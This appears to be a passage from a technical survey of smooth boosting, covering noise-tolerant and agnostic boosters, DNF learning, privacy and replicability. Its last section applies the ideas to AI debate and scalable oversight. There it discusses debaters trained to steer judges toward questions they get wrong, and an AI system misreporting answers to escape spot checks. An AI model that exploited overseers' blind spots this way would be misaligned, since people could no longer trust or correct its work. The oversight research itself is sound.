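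In the four-email example, a tree can give each distinct email its own score. With 10% flips, MadaBoost's penalty for any single email is lowest at a score of ln 9, or about 2.2, which is correct because it is positive. A linear vote cannot give all three distinct emails this score at once. The large-margin email requires a vote of 2.2 for rule A. With that vote fixed, the penalizers require a large negative vote for rule B, while the puller requires a large positive one.

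The 2023 published version is titled *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters Irrespective of Model Choice*. The two results are compatible because Long and Servedio's theorem is explicitly about linear votes. They had also noted that a booster free to choose any function could give all errors the same loss.

In practice, richer rules only partly solve the problem. Mansour and colleagues assume that the training data cover every possible input, so there are no unseen cases. Each email in the example also appears many times, and the correct labels outnumber the flips. If every email is unique, a tree that gives each one its own score memorises the flips. Sypherd and colleagues do find some practical support for the argument, because the boosters they compared performed about equally well on this kind of data once the trees were deeper.

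### Sorting emails by predictions instead of labels

Some boosters provably tolerate random label flips at any rate below 1/2. *Martingale Boosting* (Long and Servedio, 2008) describes a simple one, which sorts emails into bins by how many weak rules have classified them as spam so far and trains a separate rule for each bin.

1. In the first stage, all emails are in one bin. Train a rule on them.
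2. Move each email one step to the right if its bin's rule says "spam", and one step to the left if it says "legitimate".
3. Train a new rule for every bin, and repeat for T stages.
4. Call an email spam if at least half of the T rules it met said so.

Suppose each rule is right on at least a fraction 1/2 + γ of both the spam and the legitimate mail in its bin. A spam email then takes a random walk that drifts to the right, and a legitimate one drifts to the left. After T stages, the chance of ending on the wrong side is at most exp(−γ²T/2), and for small constant γ it is close to exp(−2γ²T). With γ = 0.1, about 230 stages bring the error to 1%, as with AdaBoost. But the booster needs a rule for every bin, or about 26,600 rules in total, though only 230 of them are applied to any one email.

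An email's bin depends only on what the rules predicted for it, not on its label, so if 20% of labels flip at random, about 20% of the labels in every large bin are wrong. A smooth booster lacks this property because it raises an email's weight when the label disagrees with the vote.

An ordinary weak learner may reach its required accuracy by calling everything in a bin legitimate, so the booster must use the labels to rebalance the bin, giving emails labelled spam and emails labelled legitimate equal total weight. Suppose only 1% of a bin is really spam and 20% of labels flip. About 20.6% of the emails will be labelled spam, nearly all of them wrongly. Rebalancing multiplies the weight of these emails by about 3.9. A legitimate email then reaches the weak learner with the wrong label about 49% of the time, so the weak learner learns almost nothing.

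The booster therefore stops at an error just above η. Adam Kalai and Servedio had proved that no booster can guarantee a lower error if it treats its weak learner as a black box. An error just above η is good enough on Long and Servedio's four emails. If the flip rate is below 25%, the booster gets less than one email in four wrong, so its error must be zero.

Kalai and Servedio had built the first booster with this tolerance by modifying an earlier algorithm of Yishay Mansour and David McAllester. Their booster splits bins to make their labels purer, merges bins with similar proportions of spam, and stops splitting bins that are nearly pure. Martingale boosting still routes emails between bins but has a more regular structure and a shorter proof.

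### Massart noise and the value of zero weight

Both of these boosters rely on a uniform flip rate, so neither covers Massart noise without modification. Diakonikolas and colleagues start from smooth boosting instead and show why its cap on example weights needs a further rule.

Suppose an email's label is wrong 20% of the time, and the current vote correctly gives it a score of 1.4. The booster uses the same weights as MadaBoost's penalty, so a copy with the right label gets a weight of e^(−1.4), about 0.25, and a copy with the wrong label gets 1. In the reweighted data, the right label has a total weight of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 and the wrong label has 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the effective noise rate on this email is 50%. The rate rises further as the vote becomes more confident. No weight exceeds the cap, but the weak learner's guarantee covers only noise rates below 1/2.

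One solution is to give zero weight to any email on which the vote is confident, whatever its label. The booster must drop copies with either label, because if it dropped only those that agree with the vote, the remaining copies would all disagree with it, and the noise rate could reach 100%. The confidence limit depends on how much noise the weak learner tolerates. With a flip rate of up to 20% and a weak learner that tolerates up to 40%, the booster drops emails at a score of about 0.98, where the effective noise rate reaches 40%.

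The vote may be confident and wrong, so the booster also checks the dropped emails as a group. If the vote disagrees with clearly more than a fraction η of their labels, the booster reduces the vote's confidence with a balancing step like the one described earlier, which returns some emails to the training data. The process ends when few emails have any weight left. It takes on the order of ln²(1/η)/γ² rounds and reaches an error just above η on the noisy labels.

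An error of η may be far above the lowest possible error. Suppose η is 20%, but only 1% of emails have unreliable labels and the rest are always labeled correctly. The true rule then disagrees with at most 0.2% of the labels. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, no efficient black-box booster can do noticeably better than η even in such cases.

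A simplified version of their argument uses η = 10%. Suppose 10% of mail is spam, and a tiny share of the legitimate mail, indistinguishable from the rest, has labels that flip 10% of the time. A weak learner can meet its requirement by always answering "legitimate" unless the booster makes spam labels about nine times heavier. But then a legitimate email with an unreliable label has an expected weight of 0.9 × 1 on the right label and 0.1 × 9 on the wrong one, which amounts to 50% noise. The booster can either accept a weak learner that always answers "legitimate", with an error of 10%, or break the condition under which the weak learner works.

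Massart boosting is still useful for problems that have no efficient weak agnostic learner to boost. Diakonikolas and colleagues use it to learn unions of rectangles, where an example is positive if its features fall inside one of several boxes. Weak agnostic learning is computationally hard even for a single rectangle.

### Arbitrary labels and the best possible cap

Standard smooth boosting does work in the agnostic model. Reweighted agnostic data are still agnostic, so the weak learner's guarantee always covers the noise it receives.

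The final error then depends on how low an error the booster guarantees for a given density. Suppose the best rule in the reference class disagrees with 20% of the labels. On a measure of density d, those examples hold at most 20%/d of the weight, so the best rule beats guessing as long as d is above 40%. An ideal agnostic weak learner can then find some rule with an advantage, and the booster can continue until the density is close to 40%. If the booster guarantees only that the error is below the density, as SmoothBoost does, the error bound is about 40%, twice the best rule's error. To match the best rule, the booster must bring the error down to half the density, which is the optimal trade-off described earlier.

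*Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting* achieves this with its balancing step. It also shows that constructions of hard-core measures with the optimal density yield agnostic boosters, and that its own booster yields a hard-core measure with almost the optimal density.

The factor of two matters more when the weak learner is imperfect. Suppose the best rule has an error of 20% and the weak learner's rules have an error up to 10 percentage points higher. The density can then fall no lower than about 50%. Gavinsky's earlier booster then guarantees an error of about 50%, which is no better than guessing, while the newer booster guarantees about 25%.

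The main version of the algorithm changes labels instead of weights. It keeps a current prediction h between −1 and 1 for each email and gives the weak learner emails from the original distribution with partly random labels. For an email labelled spam (+1), the average of the new label is (1 − h)/2. If h is 1, the new label is a coin toss, because h already matches the original label. If h is −1, the new label is always spam. The algorithm thus uses the capped weight as the probability of keeping the label instead of tossing a coin. Each useful rule brings h closer to the labels, and at γ = 0.1 the algorithm needs at most about 67 calls to the weak learner. Kalai and Varun Kanade independently found a similar algorithm in 2009, based on MadaBoost and SmoothBoost.

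Agnostic boosting can also get below the error limit of η for random flips. With 20% flips, the true rule disagrees with 20% of the labels. A booster whose final rule disagrees with at most 21% has a true error of at most 1%/0.6, or about 1.7%. The black-box limit doesn't apply because the booster uses a stronger weak learner, which finds a useful rule whenever a good rule exists, whatever the labels. The two weak rules in the four-email example don't meet this condition, because under MadaBoost's final weights calling everything spam is about 86% accurate, but neither weak rule has any advantage.

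### Agnostic boosting in 2025 and 2026

Recent work studies how many examples agnostic boosting needs. It measures a rule by its correlation with the labels, which is 1 minus twice the error, so random guessing has correlation 0. The weak learner must return a rule whose correlation is at least γ₀ times the best available, minus a fixed slack ε₀. The table omits logarithms, constants and the complexity of the weak rules, and some of the papers define the weak learner differently.

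| Booster | Labelled examples for excess error ε | With γ₀ = ε = 0.1 | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Kanade (2009) | 1/(γ₀⁴ε⁴) | 100 million | polynomial |
| Ghai and Singh (2024) | 1/(γ₀³ε³) | 1 million | polynomial |
| Ghai and Singh (2025) | 1/(γ₀²ε²), plus 1/(γ₀³ε³) unlabelled | 10,000, plus 1 million unlabelled | polynomial |
| da Cunha and colleagues (2025) | 1/(γ₀²ε²) | 10,000 | exponential in the sample size |
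| da Cunha and colleagues (2026) | 1/(γ₀²ε²) | 10,000 | polynomial in the sample size, other parameters fixed |

da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting*, need no cap at all. They run a version of AdaBoost on every possible relabelling of the sample. One of these relabellings agrees with the best rule in the reference class, and on it AdaBoost faces no noise. They then filter the resulting votes by their margins and pick the best on fresh data. Unlike the earlier boosters, whose slack ε₀ must shrink with the target error, this one works with any weak learner for which γ₀ exceeds ε₀. But a sample of 1,000 emails has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ relabellings, so nobody could run it.

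da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice (2026), in *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time*, keep nearly the same sample size and reduce the number of calls to the weak learner to the order of n^(m₀ + 3). Here n is the size of the sample and m₀ is the number of examples the weak learner needs. Since a known lower bound also grows as 1/(γ₀²ε²), the question of sample size is nearly settled. The running time is still far from practical. For a weak learner that needs 100 examples and a sample of 10,000, the bound is about 10⁴¹² calls.

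## What a cap asks of the weak learner, and what it costs

Besides its trouble with noise, Blanc and colleagues found that ordinary boosting has a second drawback, which is that the weak learner has to succeed on every distribution, even if the user cares about only one. A smooth booster with κ = 5% never gives an email more than 20 times its original probability, so the weak learner doesn't have to succeed on distributions that exceed this limit.

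The requirement becomes harder to meet as κ falls, and a lower error requires a smaller κ. A weak learner that works only on the original distribution is not enough, as Kearns and Valiant showed with monotone functions. For some problems, though, researchers know of a weak learner for smooth distributions but not one for all distributions.

### Learning an OR of ANDs

A DNF formula is an OR of ANDs, such as "spam if the email mentions a prize and a link, or a bank and a password". Blanc and colleagues give DNF formulas as their main example of a class whose known weak learners work only on smooth distributions. Jeffrey Jackson's Harmonic Sieve (1997) boosts such a learner to high accuracy in polynomial time. It requires that all inputs be equally likely and that the learner can request the label of any input.

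The weak rules are parities. A parity's output depends on whether an odd number of its chosen features are present. For every distribution, some parity or constant answer does better than guessing. Suppose the formula has ten terms and spam emails carry half of the total weight. Every spam email satisfies at least one term, so some term covers at least 5% of the total weight, all of it spam. If we write a satisfied term as 1 and an unsatisfied one as 0, the term equals an average of parities on its features, with suitable signs. At least one of these signed parities therefore has a correlation of 5% or more with the labels, which is an advantage of at least 0.025.

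The hard part is finding that parity, since 100 features have about 10³⁰ parities. The cap helps because the squared correlations of all the parities add up to at most 1/κ on a distribution of density κ. With κ = 10%, at most 10/0.05² = 4,000 parities can have a correlation of 5% or more. The learner can split the parities into groups, estimate each group's total squared correlation, and drop the groups with too little. It never has to follow more than 4,000 groups at once. Without a cap, the total can be as large as 2ⁿ for n features, so the learner may not be able to drop any groups.

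Flatter distributions also make the search faster. Klivans and Servedio made the Harmonic Sieve substantially faster by using Impagliazzo's reweighting, which keeps the distributions flatter than earlier boosters did.

### Decision lists

A decision list applies tests in order and stops at the first one that succeeds. For example, a list might label an email legitimate if it mentions an invoice, otherwise label it spam if it mentions a prize, and so on for k tests. In 1990 Avrim Blum asked whether a learner can find such a list from few examples when most features are irrelevant. Long and Servedio give a partial answer in *Attribute-efficient learning of decision lists and linear threshold functions under unconcentrated distributions*. They run MadaBoost with a simple weak learner that returns either the best single feature or a constant answer.

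On an arbitrary distribution, this weak learner's advantage may be exponentially small in k. We can write the list as a vote in which each test counts twice as much as the next. The vote's total then takes 2ᵏ evenly spaced values, one for each combination of the k relevant features. A distribution can concentrate on combinations whose total is close to zero, where no single feature is informative. The general guarantee is an advantage of 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, or about one in two million for k = 20.

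The cap prevents this concentration. Suppose all combinations are equally likely at first and κ is 10%.

1. About 5% of the combinations have a total within 0.05 × 2ᵏ of zero.
2. Under the cap, these hold at most 5%/10% = 50% of the weight.
3. The other half of the weight has larger totals, so the average size of the total is at least about 0.025 × 2ᵏ.
4. This average is a weighted sum of the single features' correlations with the label, plus a constant term. The coefficients add up to at most 2 × 2ᵏ, so some feature or constant has a correlation of at least about 1.25%.

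The advantage is therefore at least about 0.006, however long the list is. Long and Servedio prove a weaker bound that also covers non-uniform starting distributions, as long as the relevant features are not too concentrated on a few combinations. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. They extend the method to linear threshold rules with k relevant features, but the number of examples needed for these rules grows exponentially as the target error falls.

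They also tested several boosters on random decision lists with ten relevant features. The table shows the results for 1,000 examples and 1,000 features after 100 rounds. A third of the examples served as the test set.

| Booster | Error on test cases | Largest weight, as a multiple of an equal share |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 3.3% | 36.7 |
| MadaBoost | 2.6% | 20.1 |
| Gavinsky's booster | 3.5% | 14.7 |
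| SmoothBoost, γ set to 0.2 | 3.2% | 12.1 |
| SmoothBoost, γ set to 0.05 | 4.8% | 7.2 |

MadaBoost had a lower error than AdaBoost in all eight combinations of sample size and number of features. But flatter weights did not always help. SmoothBoost with γ set to 0.05 was the worst booster in this experiment, although it was the best with 100 examples and 1,000 features. AdaBoost's weights also stayed fairly flat, and Long and Servedio suggest that AdaBoost may usually behave as a smooth booster on data like these.

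### Using only the original distribution

Some methods need a weak learner only for the original distribution, but they require another assumption. Agnostic boosters that change labels instead of weights assume that the weak learner can handle arbitrary labels. *Boosting with List-Decodable Codes* (Prairie and Tan, 2026) assumes that if the class of rules to be learned contains a rule for single emails, it also contains the rule that determines whether an odd number of emails in a group are spam.

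Their booster runs the weak learner once, on groups of emails. For γ = 0.05 and a target error of 1%, each group has about 300 emails, up to a constant factor. The weak learner returns a rule for groups that is slightly better than guessing. Using Yao's XOR lemma in reverse, a decoding procedure turns this rule into a short list of rules for single emails, at least one of which is accurate. The booster then finds an accurate rule by testing the list on fresh examples.

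The result does not contradict Kearns and Valiant, because monotone functions violate the assumption. Switching a second email to spam changes the group's count from odd to even, which changes the answer from "yes" to "no".

### What it costs to draw the examples

A weak learner usually takes random examples as input, so the booster has to draw them from the reweighted distribution. The keep-or-reject sampling described earlier requires, on average, 1/κ draws from the original source for each example. If the weak learner needs 1,000 examples and κ is 5%, one round takes about 20,000 draws.

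An uncapped booster can need far more draws, because the sampler must divide all the weights by the largest one. In the earlier example, where AdaBoost raised some weights about 70,000-fold in 50 rounds, the sampler would keep only one draw in 70,000 on average. A booster can avoid this by reweighting a fixed set of examples, if the weak learner can use weights or repeated examples.

If the booster draws fresh examples every round, the total number of draws in Long and Servedio's algorithm grows as 1/κ², because it runs for on the order of 1/(κγ²) rounds and uses 1/κ draws for each example.

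### Why a weaker promise can require more examples

Blanc and colleagues study another effect of the cap, on the number of examples needed. Suppose a weak learner needs m examples to reach advantage γ, and we want a rule that is 99% accurate. If the weak learner works on every distribution, on the order of m/γ examples are always enough. If it works only on smooth distributions, some problems require about m/γ² examples, up to logarithmic factors, however much computing time is available. For γ = 0.05 and m = 1,000, that is 20,000 examples versus 400,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

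The lower figure comes from distributions that a smooth booster would never use. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of emails that the rules in the class can label in every possible way, and learning to 99% accuracy takes on the order of d examples. A weak learner that works for every distribution must succeed when the weight is spread evenly over such a set. It sees at most 1,000 of the d emails and can only guess the labels of the rest, because the labels it has seen give no information about them. To be 55% accurate overall, it must have seen at least a tenth of the set, so d is at most 10,000.

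A factor of 1/γ is unavoidable even for such a learner. If 10,000 emails have unrelated labels, a learner that memorises 1,000 of them and guesses the rest at random is 55% accurate, but 99% accuracy requires memorising nearly all the labels.

If the weak learner only has to handle smooth distributions, this argument no longer limits d. The d emails may be such a small fraction of all possible emails that the uniform distribution over them violates the cap. The weak learner may fail on that distribution, so we can infer little about the size of d from its success on smooth ones.

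Blanc and colleagues construct a problem where this matters. It could have, for example, 400 hidden tables, each with 1,024 yes/no entries. An input selects one entry from each table, and its label is the majority of the selected entries. Predicting 99% of labels correctly requires knowing a large share of the roughly 410,000 entries. Each label supplies at most one bit of information, so any learner needs on the order of 400,000 examples.

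A weak learner needs only about 1,000 examples. It creates its own 400 tables and copies each example's label into the 400 entries that the example selects. A label agrees with any one of its hidden entries about 52% of the time, so the copied tables are slightly better than guessing. When all inputs are equally likely, a vote among these tables has an advantage on the order of 1/√400, or 0.05 ignoring constants.

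The method must also work when the examples are reweighted. For example, a distribution could contain only inputs whose label disagrees with the entry from the first table. These are almost half of all inputs, so the distribution is smooth with κ just under 50%, yet the first copied table is worse than guessing on it. Blanc and colleagues prove that the copied tables are still useful on average under any smooth distribution. However, a majority vote can fail even when the average table does well, because the tables' mistakes can cluster. If every table is right on the same third of the inputs, and just under half of the tables are right on each remaining input, the average table is right about two thirds of the time but the majority vote is right only a third of the time. The learner therefore tries many cut-offs for the vote and keeps the one that does best on fresh examples. The proved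 advantage still shrinks steeply as the density κ falls, in proportion to κ^3.5, and the theorem treats κ as a constant.

A learner that did the same on every distribution would need on the order of 20,000 examples rather than 1,000, since d is on the order of 400,000 here. Boosting multiplies the 20,000 by 20 and the smooth learner's 1,000 by 400. Both products are 400,000, so the cap does not waste examples on this problem. The smooth learner needs fewer examples before boosting because its task is easier.

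### A question that remains open

Known efficient boosters use on the order of m/γ² examples for either kind of weak learner. The table gives the figures for γ = 0.05 and m = 1,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| The weak learner works on | Enough with unlimited computing time | Enough for known efficient boosters |
|---|---|---|
| every distribution | 20,000 | 400,000 |
| smooth distributions only | 400,000 | 400,000 |

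Blanc and colleagues ask whether an efficient booster can work with only the 20,000 examples in the first row. If none can, saving examples in boosting necessarily takes an impractical amount of computation. The question appeared to be open in late 2026. In the agnostic setting, da Cunha and colleagues have narrowed a similar gap between sample size and running time, but their result does not apply to this question.

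The closest recent result is by da Cunha, Larsen and Zou (2026), in *Boosting and the Expressive Power of Simple Weak Learners*. They measure the richness of the weak rules by the size of the largest set of examples on which, for every choice of labels and weights, some rule has at least a given advantage. Their efficient algorithm repeatedly resamples the data at random, runs AdaBoost on each resample until all the margins are large, and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. The number of examples it needs is proportional to this richness, measured at a somewhat smaller advantage, and they show that no booster can do much better in terms of this measure.

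This doesn't answer the question, because a weak learner may need few examples and still choose its rules from a very rich class. The new measure can also be much larger than the VC dimension. For rules that compare one of n features with a threshold, the VC dimension grows as the logarithm of n, while the new measure grows roughly as √n/γ until n reaches about 1/γ².

### Privacy: how much one record can change

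The cap also limits how much a booster depends on any one person's data, which helps with differential privacy. In Bun and colleagues' booster, one record can affect a round directly, as part of the weak learner's input, and indirectly, by changing the weights of all the other records.

To bound the indirect effect, suppose two collections of n records differ in one record, and the booster has found the same rules on both so far. Before projection, the weights differ only on that record. The projection then brings each collection's total weight back to κn. If the new record has a higher weight than the old one, none of the other weights can rise, and together they fall by the same amount. No weight can rise by more than 1, so **at most 1/(κn) of the probability moves**. With 1,000 records and κ = 10%, that is 1%. In the earlier AdaBoost illustration, replacing the mislabelled email after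 25 rounds could have moved about a quarter of the probability.

Bun and colleagues apply this to Servedio's averaging learner for linear threshold rules. If no email vector is longer than 1, replacing a record moves the weighted average by at most 4/(κn), counting both effects, which is 0.04 in this example. The learner hides the change by adding random noise to the average. The noise must be large compared with 0.04 to protect the record, but small compared with the separation s, because noise reduces the rule's advantage.

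Privacy losses add up across rounds, so a booster that needs fewer rounds can use less noise. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of records required is of order 1/(κs²) divided by the privacy loss the user will accept, so halving κ doubles it.

Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan built a private booster with capped weights in 2010, but it carried extra information about the weights from round to round, which they also had to protect. Bun and colleagues' booster passes only the rules from one round to the next.

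### Replicability: getting the same rule from new data

*Reproducibility in Learning* (Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues, 2022) studies a different kind of stability, now called replicability. Suppose two teams draw separate samples from the same source and run the same algorithm with the same random seed. The algorithm is replicable at level ρ if both get exactly the same rule with probability at least 1 − ρ.

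Two samples almost never give exactly the same averages, so a replicable algorithm has to round them. If two teams estimate a proportion as 0.512 and 0.514, rounding to a grid with spacing 0.1 gives the same answer unless a rounding boundary falls between the estimates. The shared seed places the grid at random, so the teams get different answers only 2% of the time. Making disagreement rarer requires closer estimates, and therefore more examples. Keeping the chance of disagreement below ρ takes on the order of 1/ρ² times as many examples as estimating the proportion once, or about 100 times as many for ρ = 10%.

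SmoothBoost suits this method because its weights are a fixed function of the rules found so far. If both teams have the same rules, they assign the same weight to every possible email, including emails neither has seen. Each team then uses keep-or-reject sampling to draw fresh examples from the same capped distribution. A replicable weak learner will probably return the same rule to both, and the process repeats. The teams must stop in the same round, so they need replicable rounding too when they test whether the density has fallen below κ.

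The chances of disagreement add up over the rounds. With 1,000 rounds and a target of ρ = 10%, the weak learner can disagree only about once in 10,000 runs. More rounds therefore require more reliable agreement in each round and more batches of fresh examples.

*Improved Replicable Boosting with Majority-of-Majorities* (Larsen, Mathiasen and Svendsen, 2025) reduces the number of examples needed. It first corrects the sample size that Impagliazzo and colleagues stated for their booster. The corrected bound has one term for the weak learner's examples and another for the stopping tests. The second term is of order 1/(ρ²ε⁵γ⁶) for a target error of ε, and the new algorithm reduces it to 1/(ρ²εγ³). When ρ, ε and γ are all 0.1, this term falls from ten trillion examples to one million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

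The new algorithm uses two layers of voting. The lower layer is a version of SmoothBoost that aims only for an error of 1/16, so it can use a high density and few rounds. The upper layer treats each resulting vote as a fairly accurate rule and combines on the order of ln(1/ε) of them. The upper layer gives the most weight to the emails with the highest count of mistakes. If the emails that reach a new highest count make up too small a share of the source, the booster lowers their count by one, which merges them with the next group and keeps the weights smooth. The projection method of Barak and colleagues would also need few rounds, but both teams would have to agree on its scaling factor, and Larsen and colleagues found that this agreement requires more examples than their two-layer method.

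No choice of booster can eliminate all the extra examples that replicability requires. Ordinary learning from a class of N rules to error ε takes on the order of log N/ε examples when one of the rules is perfect. *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning* (2026) proves that for some classes, a replicable learner needs about (log N)^1.5/ε, up to smaller factors. For such a class with 2¹⁰⁰ rules, that is roughly ten times as many.

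## Overseers who are shown selected cases

A weak learner's guarantee applies only to certain distributions, so it no longer holds when the booster uses others. Similarly, a judge who answers 99% of everyday questions correctly may do far worse on questions that someone else has selected.

This matters for AI debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex for a person to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large change to a software project. One AI system writes the change and another looks for flaws. The second system claims that a function returns a wrong value, the first traces through the function to defend it, and the dispute narrows to a question such as which version of a library is installed. A person can settle that question without understanding the rest of the code,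 and the verdict is used to train both systems.

The overseer is the person or model that gives the verdict. The reference distribution consists of the questions on which the overseer's error rate is measured or assumed, and the induced distribution consists of the questions the overseer actually receives from debates. Irving (2025) warns in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that the two can be very different, because trained debaters might concentrate on strange questions, most of which fall within the small fraction that the overseer gets wrong.

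This selection can arise without anyone intending it. A debater defending a false answer wins only if the judge makes a mistake, so training rewards any behavior that leads to questions the judge gets wrong. As with AdaBoost's example weights, nothing limits how far the questions can concentrate on a few cases.

### What a cap on the questions would guarantee

The β/κ inequality applies directly here, although Irving does not use it. Suppose a judge has error rate β on the reference distribution, and the distribution of questions that come up in debates has density κ relative to the reference distribution. The judge is then wrong on at most β/κ of the questions in debates. For a judge with a 1% error rate, the limits are as follows.

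| Density of the debate questions | Highest possible error rate in debates |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 5% | 20% |
| 2% | 50% |
| 1% or less, or no cap | 100% |

At a density of 2%, the judge may do no better than chance, in which case the debaters would have found something like a hard-core measure for this one judge.

The guarantee is an average over all debates. Suppose 1% of debates concern tax law. Even if the questions from all debates have a combined density of 5%, those from the tax debates may have a density of only 0.05%, and the judge could be wrong on all of them.

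A cap is also harder to enforce in a debate than in a booster, because a booster computes its own weights. Irving notes that we can learn the induced distribution from the trained debaters' behaviour, but we may not know people's natural distribution of questions. Many debate questions will also be new. If the induced distribution includes a question about a particular library in a particular project, and the reference distribution has no such question, then the induced distribution isn't smooth for any κ. Grouping questions by kind would avoid this problem, but the debaters could still pick the hardest questions of each kind.

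### Letting one debater overrule the judge

Irving's proposal assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the reference distribution, and that nobody knows where those errors are. It does not cap the questions. In the debate, Alice defends a statement and Bob attacks it. Bob first chooses a classifier that rejects questions making up at most a fraction ε of the reference distribution. Whenever the debate puts a rejected question to the judge, Bob may replace the judge's answer with any other.

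If the statement is false, Bob can reject exactly the questions that the judge gets wrong and supply the right answers, so the debate runs as if the judge made no mistakes. If the statement is true, Bob can use the same ability to spoil good evidence. Irving concludes that, between debaters with unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if some argument for the statement is robust to an ε fraction of errors.

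Suppose the reference distribution is uniform over 1,000 questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can reject ten of them. If eleven questions would each establish Alice's statement, Bob can't reject them all, and Alice can rely on one that remains. If only ten would, Bob rejects them all. Alice then loses with a true statement, even if the judge would have answered all ten correctly.

A classifier that covers every possible question is too large to write down. Irving instead saves a snapshot of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate begins. During the debate, anyone can ask Cliff whether to reject a given question, and Cliff returns to the saved state after each answer, so the answers can't adapt to how the debate is going. Counting Cliff's rejections on questions drawn from the reference distribution shows whether he rejects too many. With ε at 1%, a sample of 10,000 questions should contain about 100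 rejections, and a Cliff that rejects 2% would be easy to detect because he would reject about 200.

Cliff would have to work out a great deal before the debate starts, which could be very hard. Irving suggests building Cliff up gradually during the debate but doesn't know how, because the same question for the judge may come up in different branches of an argument. The rule's effect is also less clear when the debaters have limited computing power.

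### Setting the error rate, and arguments that rest on very little

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could decide on a value for ε. Many of the questions we would want a judge to answer have no known right answers to compare with.

Irving offered two ways to estimate ε, the judge's error rate. One is to compare the judge's answers with more accurate ones, which we can sometimes get by spending more, for example on a team of experts with plenty of time. This also requires knowing the reference distribution, which Irving concedes is hard. If the judge and the experts disagree on 12 of 1,000 sampled questions, the judge's error rate may be about 1.2%. But this comparison misses any mistake they share, and shared mistakes are a large part of what people mean by systematic human error.

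The second way to choose ε is to raise it until the debates stop making progress on the task and then lower it a little. Irving admits that this "isn't amazing" but expects to need the same approach for other safety settings that reduce capability somewhat. The resulting ε is the largest error rate one can assume while the debates still make progress, but the judge's real error rate may be higher.

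Dai's other objection concerns statements whose evidence makes up only a tiny part of the reference distribution. Suppose the judge can tell whether any given program eventually stops, the reference distribution is uniform over programs, and the debate is about one particular program. The relevant answers concern a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob can reject every one of them. It is then very hard for Alice to make her case unless there is a proof that doesn't need the judge.

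Irving's reply didn't address this case. The last row of the table above suggests that the problem is the assumption rather than Bob's rule. If all the relevant questions fit inside a fraction ε of the reference distribution, a judge who satisfies the assumption could be wrong on every one of them. The judge's answers would then be useless as evidence in this protocol or any other that relies on the same assumption.

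Dai also asked whether Bob sees the statement before choosing what to reject, as he does in Irving's snapshot version. Making Bob choose earlier would stop him from tailoring the rejections to one statement, but he would then have a single allowance of rejections for all debates. He might win more debates by using it to undermine true arguments than to make up for the judge's mistakes.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected that a single error rate does not capture the structure of human errors. People make more mistakes when they are ill, tired, rushed or flattered, and someone who manipulates a judge can choose the direction of the judge's errors. A debater who wears the judge down can therefore raise the error rate, as well as steer towards questions the judge already gets wrong.

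### Counting errors among the task's own questions

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, measure the fraction of wrong answers over a smaller set, the questions used in the task itself. Their method also needs only one AI system instead of two evenly matched debaters, one of whom tells the truth.

Suppose a task requires 10,000 human judgements, and an AI system reports what the answers would be and what result follows. Chen and colleagues call the task ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the answers never changes the result. If ε is 1%, the system would have to misreport more than 100 answers to get a false result accepted. A person who checks 460 answers at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one of these. The same number of checks would be enough for a task with a million judgements.

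The full method requires more verification because later questions can depend on earlier answers. A system that could revise its earlier answers after learning which ones the person will check might avoid detection. To prevent this, one version requires the system to first send checksums, which are short codes computed from the full lists of questions and answers, and later prove that what it reveals is consistent with them. In the version that needs the fewest human checks, the number of checks grows only as 1/ε.

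Dai's example is less of a problem here, because irrelevant questions no longer count towards the total. But the assumption about the judge is stronger, because it has to hold for the questions in this task, and a 1% error rate on everyday questions may be weak evidence that it does. However, the task's procedure is fixed at the start, which limits the system's opportunities to steer towards questions that the judge gets wrong.

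Some tasks are not robust. For example, one bad clause can ruin a contract, so a reviewer can't confirm that every clause is sound by checking a sample. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no method of this kind works for all tasks. If the result depends on every answer and the answers follow no pattern, the verifier has to check them all.

### Asking several judges

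Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust. For instance, one could rephrase a question, or ask several people and take the majority answer. This helps less if the judges make the same mistakes.

Reliability amplification, proposed in 2016, addresses the favourable case, in which an AI agent has a small chance of behaving badly whatever the input. It combines several copies of the agent. Three copies discuss what to do, each proposes an action, and they vote on the proposals. In the simplest case, where a question has one right answer and each copy fails independently with probability p, the majority is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³, the formula from Schapire's first construction. At p = 1%, this is about 0.03%.

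The same vote raises the error rate on inputs where a copy usually fails. If each copy is wrong 90% of the time on a certain question, the majority is wrong 97% of the time. A judge with an average error rate of 1% might have a 1% chance of a slip on every question, in which case voting helps greatly, or might always get the same 1% of questions wrong, in which case voting doesn't help and debaters can look for those questions. Researchers treat failures that depend on the input as a separate problem, called security amplification.

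Schapire's construction avoids this by training its three rules on different distributions, and a panel of judges would likewise need people or models with different weaknesses. Even independent failures can be hard to remove by voting when there are many acceptable answers. If 99 of 100 possible answers are good and the copies don't agree on any of them, voting can't identify the bad one, and the error stays at 1%.

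### Sampling the claims that matter

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) return to two debaters and calculate which parts of an argument to check. Alice splits a claim into sub-claims and states which of them are true. Bob then either shows that the claim depends too delicately on the sub-claims, in which case Alice loses, or picks one sub-claim at random for further debate.

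Suppose everyone agrees to accept a statistical assumption if most of the published papers in a field support it and are correct. There are 600 papers, and Alice says that 400 qualify. If the assumption fails this test, at most 300 papers qualify, so at least 100 of Alice's 400 do not. A paper drawn at random from her 400 therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of being one that doesn't qualify. Sixteen independent draws would miss all of these papers at most about 1% of the time.

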